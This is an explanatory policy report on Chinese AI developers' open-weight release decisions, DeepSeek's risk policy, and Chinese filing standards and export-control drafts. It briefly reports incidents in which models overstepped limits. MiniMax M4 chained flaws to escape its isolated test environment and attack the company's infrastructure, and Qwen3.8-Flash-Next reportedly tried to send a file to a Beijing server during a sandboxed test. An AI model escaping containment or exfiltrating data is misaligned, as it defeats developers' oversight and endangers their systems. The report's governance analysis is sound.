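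This answers the objection for the company that takes each new step. If DeepSeek wants to publish weights that match or pass the best open model, it has to compare them with the red lines as well as with competing models. At some point between 60 and 75, that comparison should lead it to stop.

It does much less for the companies that follow, and DeepSeek will often be one of them. The policy requires a red-line analysis at L2 and L3 but not at L1. If a careless rival has already published a model that crosses the red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model that also crosses it, without doing the analysis that would reveal this. A fixed limit is needed most in this case.

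Two other rules partly close the gap. DeepSeek undertakes not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and this does not appear to depend on the level. 程 also reports that each risk estimate must record the severity and likelihood of the harm, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution is presumably meant to catch danger that builds up over many small steps. A committee that took this requirement seriously would object to the 75 even if the 70 was already public. But DeepSeek has not said how much cumulative risk is too much. A simpler fix would be to run the red-line analysis at every level.

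Rivals' actions don't change the lines, but DeepSeek can revise the policy with approval from its own committee. The framework is already in its second version.

### How the policy compares with the Seoul duties

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so comparing its policy with them shows how good the policy is, not whether DeepSeek broke a promise. The policy is stricter in one respect, because DeepSeek requires a margin below the red line before it publishes L3 weights, while a Seoul signatory may release a model whose risk is just below its threshold. DeepSeek is right to require a margin because tests are imprecise and nobody can recall published weights.

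But outsiders can't see the margin. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, records the margin internally and does not promise to publish the full analysis. Two honest committees could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin, and a dishonest committee could misstate it.

The Seoul pledges don't require numbers either, and the leading American companies have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable, and finds it unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives. DeepSeek at least names the body whose approval it needs, though management has seats on it. But the pledges do require companies to explain their thresholds and how they applied them. Referring to someone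 else's framework covers some of this, but DeepSeek's reasoning for a particular L3 decision would mostly stay private.

The summary would also be hard to grade alongside other companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other industries, and a twelve-page summary probably covers too few of them.

A more basic difference is that the Seoul promise to stop covers development as well as deployment, while DeepSeek's rule concerns release. DeepSeek promises assessments during training, but its listed responses to an unacceptable risk are to pause the release, change the version or remove the capability, not to stop training. An extremely dangerous model could still be stolen from the company's own servers, a risk DeepSeek acknowledges by promising to protect its unreleased weights.

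The most useful commitment for outsiders is that every general-purpose model DeepSeek releases should come with a model card, a short document describing the model. According to 程, the card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, and summarise the results, including any from outside testers. It must also explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model.

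Anyone will be able to check this on the day of DeepSeek's next release. Chinese developers have very rarely published safety results by launch, so a card with real results in four areas would be a considerable change. If the card has only one sentence stating that the model passed, the policy will have changed little. The summary of reasons is the part to read first, because DeepSeek would have to explain there why an L2 or L3 model's weights were safe enough to release.

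### What prompted the policy

The only reason DeepSeek gives is rising capability. In the document's opening, which 钛媒体 (2026) quotes in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, DeepSeek writes that models have improved greatly and that a growing amount of research suggests the most advanced ones may be able to cause systemic harm. This reason is plausible but incomplete, since V4 Pro would be L1 in every area if DeepSeek grades capability. In that case, the strict rules would not have constrained DeepSeek on the day it published them. Either it expects its next models to be much stronger, or it saw a good time to make a promise that was still easy to keep.

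The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 is a documented source for the red lines in DeepSeek's rules, but the reference to it doesn't show that it prompted DeepSeek to write a policy. A company that had already decided to write one would also look for a standard to borrow.

Concordia AI's test is a more likely trigger. Concordia AI published it on 25 November, and the policy followed eight days later. 程 treats the two as parts of one effort. DeepSeek could hardly have set up a committee and written a framework in eight days, so the work must have overlapped. DeepSeek may have ordered the test because it was already drafting the rules. Concordia AI also helped write the framework that DeepSeek used for its red lines, which would explain why the policy and the test cover nearly the same risks.

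The argument that Chinese ethics rules shaped DeepSeek's release rules is based on its committee. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology call for committees of at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and nearly the same name, so the company seems to be complying with the measures or preparing to. But the measures also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek only invites outsiders when it sees a need. The measures may explain why DeepSeek has such a committee, but they don't explain the three levels or the tests without guardrails.

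European influence is visible mainly in the vocabulary. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term in its AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas are almost identical. Signatories of the code also base release decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), and DeepSeek frames its own decision the same way. The match is too close to be a coincidence, but the ideas could have reached DeepSeek through Concordia AI or other companies' policies. DeepSeek has customers abroad and a reason to prepare for European regulators, but it has not stated in any publication that it wrote the policy for them.

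American companies' announcements probably affected, at most, when DeepSeek published its rules. OpenAI described its own controls on 18 November, including a pause in training an internal model, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model. Chinese reports presented DeepSeek's policy as part of the same movement. But DeepSeek published its twelve pages of rules only three days after Anthropic's announcement, which is enough time to decide to publish them but too little to write them in response.

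## Which models were released openly and which were withheld

DeepSeek's December 2026 rules apply to future models. Before those rules, DeepSeek and Zhipu routinely published the weights of their main models, and the only known delay for safety reasons was two weeks, at Zhipu. Alibaba was less consistent. In 2026 it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and then kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed.

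The table covers the main releases since the three companies signed the Chinese pledges. It also includes M4 from MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that signed both sets of pledges.

| Date | Model | Weights | Delay or restriction on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open, MIT licence | None known |
| 2026, before August | Strongest Qwen 3.6 (Alibaba) | Closed | None known |
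| April 2026, updated in August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | None known |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Open, MIT licence | None known |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Open, but Alibaba seeks a share of outside hosts' revenue | None known |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Hosted first, then open | Two-week delay to test and strengthen safeguards |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash (Alibaba) | Open | None known |
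| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Closed | Less training data on attacks; extra safety training on weapons |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | Promised, but not available at launch | Some hacking abilities cut; weights to follow safety tests |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | None known |

### DeepSeek's open releases

A month after signing the Chinese pledges, DeepSeek posted R1's weights with a technical report that had no substantial safety section. V4 Pro followed in April 2026, about seven months before Concordia AI published its assessment. DeepSeek is not known to have delayed a model, or removed an ability from one, because of a safety concern.

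This doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise. The Chinese pledges require red-teaming before release and "appropriate" measures for open-source projects, and DeepSeek may have done both in private. Showing a breach would require evidence that the company skipped the tests, or that it found a serious risk and released the model without addressing it, and no such evidence is public.

Chinese start-ups have good commercial reasons to publish their weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how much attention an open release can attract while they are looking for investors and staff. He adds that Chinese developers have limited access to advanced chips, so they struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. If a developer publishes its weights, other companies can run the model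 on their own chips, and the developer can keep more of its chips for training.

A start-up loses something by withholding its weights, so a delay by Zhipu or DeepSeek is better evidence of a safety concern than the same delay by a company with plenty of servers.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 without any known delay. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that the model's capabilities had led policy analysts to warn of a possible change in Chinese regulation. In August, Zhipu said it would delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's skill at hacking.

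This decision has the clearest safety explanation of any made by the three companies. Zhipu gave a specific reason, and outside tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability support it.

Publicity is a more plausible commercial motive for the delay than revenue, because announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately also advertises it. The delay might also have made Zhipu some money, since for two weeks anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to use its servers. But Zhipu's platform and API brought in about 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or roughly 63 million in an average fortnight, and exclusive access to one new model would have added only a fraction of that.

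The bigger doubt is what the delay achieved. Zhipu announced in advance that it would last two weeks, which is odd if the test results were supposed to decide whether the model was released. Two weeks is also very little time to retrain and retest a large model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. If Irregular tested the strengthened version, Zhipu's work in those two weeks did not produce reliable refusals.

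Zhipu has since launched GLM-5.4. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) compares coding scores and places it slightly ahead of Qwen4-Max. It is unclear whether Zhipu also delayed releasing this model's weights. A second delay would suggest that the company now has a procedure, not just a one-off concern about GLM-5.3.

### Alibaba closes, opens and closes again

Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster thinks it most likely did so for commercial reasons. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has more capacity to serve users than the start-ups do, and a customer who comes for the model may also rent storage and computing power.

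Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 3 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). This time it released the weights. Webster reports that it also followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside inference providers, which run other developers' models on their own servers and charge for access.

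A revenue share addresses the main commercial drawback of open weights, which is that outside hosts have no training costs to recover and can therefore undercut the developer on price. If a host sold $10 million of access to Qwen3.8-Max and owed Alibaba a tenth of it (both figures are invented), Alibaba would earn $1 million from customers who don't use its cloud. The revenue share might also have a small safety benefit, because Alibaba would know which large companies were hosting the model, though not who was running the weights privately.

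Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max, which followed three months later. It opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba can't have withheld Qwen4-Max's weights merely because the model was too big for outsiders to run.

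Only the top of the Qwen4 range is closed. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it would release the small and mid-sized Qwen4 models openly one after another, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. A compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to 凤凰网科技's *性能越级千亿模型，阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The model scored 25 on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about half the score of the best open models.

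Both explanations predict this split. A company seeking profit would give away its small models to attract developers and charge for the big one, while a company worried about misuse would also give away the small models because they can do less harm.

### The new precautions in Qwen4-Max

Alibaba announced more safety work for Qwen4-Max than it is known to have announced for earlier Qwen models. According to Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026), it filtered the training data to remove offensive hacking abilities but kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Stan adds that Alibaba gave the model extra safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

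Alibaba's filtering of training data suggests that its precautions and its closed weights were not parts of one safety decision. Unlike guardrails, filtered training data still protects a model after its weights are public. The filtering would therefore have made an open release safer, but Alibaba kept the weights closed. A company offering only a hosted model could have relied more on filters and account checks on the service.

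An engineer at Alibaba could reasonably have concluded that the precautions were good enough for a hosted service but not for a download. Filtering for hacking is imperfect, because a model that can find a flaw in order to fix it already has much of the ability an attacker needs. The training on weapons risks may also largely teach the model to refuse, and anyone with the weights could weaken those refusals. But Alibaba isn't known to have given any reason for withholding the weights.

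Stan links the precautions to criticism of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian developer Cohere, which sells competing models, said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere's criticism may help explain why Alibaba talked about safety in November, but it doesn't explain the closed weights well, because it concerned a smaller model and Alibaba kept releasing smaller models openly.

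Competing open models also weaken the safety explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, a leading open model, scored well above Qwen4-Max on one benchmark of computer tasks. Withholding Qwen4-Max protects people less if attackers can already download a model that is about as capable. However, these scores measure general coding and computer use, and Qwen4-Max could still have been unusually dangerous in some area that Alibaba tested and didn't disclose.

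Alibaba probably kept both Qwen 3.6 and Qwen4-Max closed mainly for commercial reasons. There is little sign of any other motive for Qwen 3.6, but safety is a plausible secondary reason for Qwen4-Max.

### Evidence that would separate safety from commerce

The best evidence of why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights would be a document dated before the launch. If records showed that Alibaba set a limit on hacking ability in September, measured the model above it in October and closed the weights in November, the safety explanation would be hard to dispute. Minutes in which the cloud division forecast its losses from an open release would be almost as strong evidence of a commercial motive. Neither kind of document is likely to become public soon.

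Outsiders can instead look at how a company treats paying customers. A developer that fears misuse should be willing to lose some business by vetting customers or removing abilities they would pay for. Alibaba removed offensive cybersecurity data, which may have lost it a few customers in the security industry. But it also cut its prices and made the model generally available after five days, as a company would if it wanted as many users as possible.

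If Alibaba sold copies of the weights to large companies under ordinary commercial contracts, the danger of losing control of them would evidently not be its reason for withholding them from the public.

If Alibaba publishes Qwen4-Max after a successor arrives, the timing alone will not show why it withheld the model. Cynics will say it had finished making money from it, but a cautious company might also wait until rivals had released stronger open models and one more would add little risk. Outsiders can distinguish these motives only if Alibaba says now what would have to change before it published the weights.

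Fear of copying is hard to separate from a company's other reasons for withholding a model. Open weights let a rival fine-tune the model and sell the result, so even a company with no cloud business to protect has a reason to withhold them. Withholding weights only partly prevents copying, because a rival can still train its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). A company mainly worried about copying would probably limit unusually heavy use of its API and say little about its methods, while limits on dangerous topics would not protect it from copying.

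Investors seem to reward a strong model more than any particular way of releasing it. Alibaba's shares surged when it unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, according to Gulf Times' *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026). MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% after it launched M4, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), although nobody could download that model yet.

It is also hard to conclude much from a late release without knowing the reason for it. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, the blogger 有机大橘子 (2026) reports a rumour that several of MiniMax's competitors had delayed their next models until January. They might have been running safety tests, waiting for chips or fixing bugs.

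### MiniMax M4

MiniMax did more than Alibaba to restrict its new model, M4, and explained its decision better. In the company's own tests, M4, launched on 3 December, broke peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known break, and found and patched serious flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. It also combined several flaws to escape its isolated test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

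MiniMax then restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, describes this as a separate Cyber edition for approved security researchers. MiniMax plans internal and external safety tests before it publishes the weights. It hopes the tests will take only weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

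The restrictions apply to MiniMax's paying customers, so they are stronger evidence of a safety motive than closed weights alone would be. MiniMax gave up sales it could have made. It might recover the money by charging more for the Cyber edition, but a company interested only in charging some customers more would be unlikely to limit that edition to a few Chinese research institutions.

MiniMax does publish some attack research. Ten days before the launch, it published papers and code for attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes that an internal model had helped to find, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). This is compatible with withholding the model, because publishing an attack exposes only an experimental scheme that few people are likely to depend on, while publishing the model would give everyone a tool for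 finding more attacks.

MiniMax has commercial reasons both to release M4's weights and to delay. It writes in its launch post that it ran into power limits on several kinds of chip while developing M4, and letting others host the model could relieve some of the strain. But it designed M4 to run efficiently on Chinese chips, so it may be able to serve many customers itself, and it has no competition in hosting the model until the weights are released. MiniMax also describes the model's architecture in some detail in the post, which suggests that fear of copying wasn't the main reason for the delay.

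Once MiniMax publishes the weights, the risk will depend on how it limited the public version's hacking ability. If it used a filter on its servers, the weights will contain the full ability. If it trained the model not to use the ability, someone may be able to reverse that training. The outside evaluators would need to try this before release, and their results would be more informative than the release date.

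M4 is already being counted as an open model, though its weights have not been released. 有机大橘子 ranks it joint first among open models with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Artificial Analysis lists it as closed for now, as IT之家 reports. Artificial Analysis is right, because MiniMax may never release the weights if the evaluations go badly and it keeps its word.

### Whether the pledges played any part

MiniMax's plan closely resembles the procedure in the Seoul pledges, which is to test the model for severe risks, reduce them, involve outsiders and only then decide whether to release the weights. Zhipu, which also signed in Seoul, followed a shorter version of this procedure with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, and neither is known to have given a safety reason for withholding a particular model's weights. This difference could support an argument that the Seoul pledges work.

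The argument that the pledges influenced these decisions is weak, however, because it rests on only two cases. Zhipu had already signed when it released GLM-5.2 without a known delay. Two months later its pledge was the same, but its model's score on ExploitBench had more than doubled. M4 was also exceptionally good at hacking. Rising capability is enough to explain both decisions without the pledges.

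None of these four companies is known to have cited the Seoul or Chinese pledges as its reason for delaying, restricting or withholding a model. Zhipu and MiniMax both cited their models' capabilities instead. Liu Wei, a Beijing academic whom Ma quotes, calls the recent restrictions "self-initiated" and describes them as stricter thresholds for the most advanced systems, "not an abandonment of open sourcing". The companies' silence about the pledges is weak evidence that the pledges did not drive these decisions, because firms that sign public pledges to earn trust have good reason to point out when they keep one. The evidence is only weak because a company can keep a pledge without mentioning it.

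It is equally hard to show that the open releases broke the signatories' pledges. Zhipu broke its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but releasing GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 broke another promise only if the risk remaining after mitigations exceeded Zhipu's threshold, which it has never published.

The pledges may not explain these delays, since Moonshot planned a similar one and was on neither the Seoul list of signatories nor the first Chinese list. It planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, a delay almost as long as Zhipu's.

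## What Chinese law requires before a model is released

Chinese law sets much stricter conditions for running an AI service in China than for publishing a model's weights. The authorities must assess a chatbot before a company opens it to the Chinese public. Until October 2026, no Chinese rule required a comparable check before the company uploaded the same model's weights to a foreign website.

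### Whom the 2023 measures cover

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that sells access through an API also counts as a provider, as the Library of Congress (2023) notes in its summary of the final text.

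The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The Chengdu company could therefore train its model, test it and use it in its own offices for years without being covered.

Once the chatbot launches, the company must use lawful training data, protect what users type in, label generated content and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model by retraining or similar steps, and report it to the authorities. Officials can order the company to correct a fault or suspend the service, and they can enforce all these rules because the company controls the servers.

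The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress, the final version requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Regulators read that phrase broadly enough to include an ordinary chatbot that anyone can use.

### The filing procedure

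The Chengdu company first tests its model and writes a safety self-assessment. It sends this to the CAC's Sichuan office, along with its user agreement, its instructions for labelling training data, its blocked keyword list and its test questions.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model with its own questions. If satisfied, it sends the application to the national CAC for another review. An approved service is added to a public list and receives a filing number, which the company must display in its product. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company is expected to wait for approval before releasing the chatbot.

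A company must also make a separate algorithm filing online within ten working days of launch, describing the type of algorithm and what the service uses it for. A company that builds its chatbot on another developer's approved model through an API can complete a shorter registration with the provincial office instead of going through the full procedure.

The procedure assesses a service together with its guardrails. The application includes the keyword list, and a filter that blocks a bad answer helps the company pass just as a well-trained model would. Even a thorough filing is therefore limited evidence about the model itself, which people abroad will download without the filter.

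### The pass marks

China's cybersecurity standards committee put numbers on the assessment in February 2024, in a technical document known as TC260-003. It set these minimum requirements:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
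| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss some sensitive subjects acceptably.

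A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, and answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and still pass. These failure rates might be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but the test is a poor way to measure catastrophic risks because one usable set of instructions for growing a pathogen would count no more than one offensive joke.

A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but companies have little choice but to follow it because regulators use these requirements in filing. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that casts doubt on how enforceable the stricter parts are, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

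### Which risks the tests cover

TC260-003 sorts 31 risks into five groups. It treats eight as violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice.

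This list fits the purpose of the rules. Carnegie Endowment research from 2023 found that information control was a central goal of China's three main regulations on algorithms and AI, and a regulator with that goal mainly needs to know what a chatbot will tell the public.

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control have no category of their own in the required tests. Some dangerous requests could fall under other categories, such as terrorism for help with a bomb plot or harm to health for a question about poisoning someone. But the tests only check whether the chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, not whether the model could break into a company network over several hours, interfere with its own shutdown or help a novice complete a laboratory step.

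TC260-003 also told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, so the warning didn't change the results companies had to file.

The 2025 national standard still doesn't seem to address the risk that someone could misuse a downloaded model in a severe attack. According to CSET, the final version goes into much more detail than an earlier draft about good practices, such as keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted material out of training data. These practices are useful protections for Chinese users and writers, but they have very little to do with that risk.

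### What changes when the company uploads the weights

The Interim Measures cover services that provide generated content to the public in China. Model weights posted on a foreign website don't generate anything until someone runs them. On the most natural reading, the upload therefore needs no filing, and a Chinese company that published weights but never opened a chatbot in China would not have to file.

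The argument that publishing weights makes a company a provider is weak. A regulator could stretch the definition, which covers services offered through an API "or other means", to include weights that people in China might download. But the company would still be supplying a model and not its output, and the CAC is not known to have objected on this ground to the many models Chinese developers have published openly.

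The table shows who has which duty. It assumes that the person abroad downloads the weights and runs them on a server outside China.

| Duty | Company running the chatbot in China | Company uploading the weights | Person abroad running the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | Yes | No | Only if they serve the Chinese public |
| Blocking and reporting illegal content | Yes | No | Only if they serve the Chinese public |
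| Labelling generated content | Yes | No | Only if they serve the Chinese public |
| Ethics review of the research | If the work raises ethical risks | Same review of the research; no known separate review of the upload | No |
| Export registration, since 16 October 2026 | No | Probably, if the model is on the draft list | No |
| Export licence, if the draft becomes final | No | Yes, if the model is on the list, but usually automatic | No |

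The Chinese authorities have little power over the person abroad. If that person offered a chatbot to users in China without following the rules, the CAC could have it blocked. If they offered it only to users in Brazil, they would be subject to Brazilian law and to whatever licence the Chengdu company attached to the weights.

The filing can still affect people abroad indirectly. If the company trained its model to give approved answers on Chinese politics so that the chatbot would pass, the weights retain the effects of that training wherever they are used. NIST's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated official Chinese narratives is consistent with this. A user in Brazil may therefore get a model that its developer tested carefully on Chinese politics but never on pathogens.

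### Later rules and their legal force

Since 2023, the Chinese authorities have issued several documents on AI risks more broadly, which vary widely in how far they bind companies.

The Cybersecurity Law has the most legal authority but the least detail on AI. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies but gives later rules a basis in statute. A company couldn't use the article to work out whether its model was too dangerous to upload.

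China has no general AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500 it has published no official draft.

AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes severe risks but doesn't bind companies. The standards committee and other bodies published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control and the risk of AI spreading knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers risks from open models, which can pass their defects on to products built with them and help criminals train harmful versions. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, lists the framework among recent Chinese measures on AI and data, several of which are binding, but a company can't be fined for ignoring the framework. Regulators could turn parts of it into standards later, which gives companies some reason to read it.

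The ethics-review rules are more relevant to open weights because they cover research and development, so they can apply to a company that offers no public service. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for AI on 3 April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. These build on the general 2023 measures, which make each institution primarily responsible for reviewing its own work. DeepSeek described its ethics committee in a policy published on 3 December 2026, eight months after the AI measures, so both sets of measures may have influenced the policy.

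The 2023 measures also list some sensitive projects that need a second review by outside experts. The AI projects on the list are models able to mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous systems making decisions that affect safety or health, and systems that join people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour or health. No item on the list requires a second review because a model could help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. An ethics committee could still ask about biological weapons, but it works for the company whose model it is reviewing.

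The newest rules from 2026 concern particular uses of AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes July developments on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, and connects them through the principle that AI should not "harm, deceive or exploit" people. That principle is closer to DeepSeek's category of harmful manipulation than the 2023 measures were. But the rules for human-like chatbots mostly concern how a provider treats its users, so they are of little use for a model that somebody else has downloaded.

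Government policy has mainly supported open models. The State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy promotes an open-source ecosystem, according to HSF Kramer. No known binding rule from 2026 requires developers to test a model for severe misuse before publishing its weights; the closest measure is a draft on exports.

### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 of the 40 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

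荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the criteria for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of its training data. A model trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data law, would be restricted if its developer offers it as a service. One trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be prohibited.

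The threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations is high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and a model that used 100 billion would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A model could have 2 trillion parameters in total and still be well below it, so the parameter count and the ranking will probably cover more Chinese models than the calculation threshold.

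Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not exceed it, but 荣 counts the model among the top ten, which would be enough. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B is far below the parameter limit and far from the top of the rankings.

Like DeepSeek's three levels, the ranking condition shifts when competitors release better models. The result could also depend on the leaderboard, since a model might rank in the top ten for coding and thirtieth for biology.

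The draft distinguishes sharply between ways of reaching foreign users. The commerce ministry explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
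| Installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence available |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, with an ordinary licence needed unless an exception applies |
| Weights published for the first time | Covered, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

Alibaba could therefore keep selling customers in Singapore access to Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but installing the model on a Singaporean bank's own servers would be a controlled export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers.

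These priorities are mostly the opposite of those a safety agreement would have. Providing a model to a bank that Alibaba knows by name, and could bind with a contract, would require more paperwork than releasing it to the world. The rules make more sense if the ministry mainly wants to know where valuable technology is going and who will own it.

### Weights published for the first time

The exemption for public technology covers weights that are already public, so it doesn't settle how the controls treat a new model, whose weights become public only when the company first uploads them. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models released openly in the past are outside the controls, and future open releases can get automatic licences.

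For an ordinary licence, China's general rules on technology exports give officials up to 30 working days to decide on an application, and up to 15 more to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract. With the automatic licence for open releases, the ministry promises that companies can generally export as soon as they report. If the Chengdu company's model were on the list, the company would have to file before uploading it but probably wouldn't have to wait long.

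A temporary duty already applies under Announcement No. 48, in which the two ministries published the draft. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies. The duty covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which the Chengdu company would be doing if it posted its weights under the MIT licence. The company has to judge for itself whether its model is on the list.

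*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new system and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. That was only a week after the announcement, so registration can't have delayed them for long. The account didn't name the models. As a government-friendly outlet, it had an obvious reason to report that the system was easy to use, but the reported speed is consistent with what the ministry had promised.

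The registration form seems to have little to do with safety testing. According to Announcement No. 48, the main information required is the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The list does not include results from tests on cyberattacks or biological weapons. These requirements suit a sale to one foreign company better than a free upload that anyone with an internet connection can download.

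Companies might also find a way around the licence. The Chengdu company could first publish its weights on a Chinese website, then upload them abroad and argue that the controls did not cover them because they were already public. Officials could answer that the first publication was already an export because foreigners could download the model from the Chinese site. The final text would have to settle which interpretation applies.

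Even with these weaknesses, the draft would give the state advance notice, which it has lacked. Officials would hear about a listed model before its weights were public, while they could still ask the company to wait. The ministry also qualifies its promise of quick approval with the word "basically" (基本), which might give an official enough room to stop a particular release.

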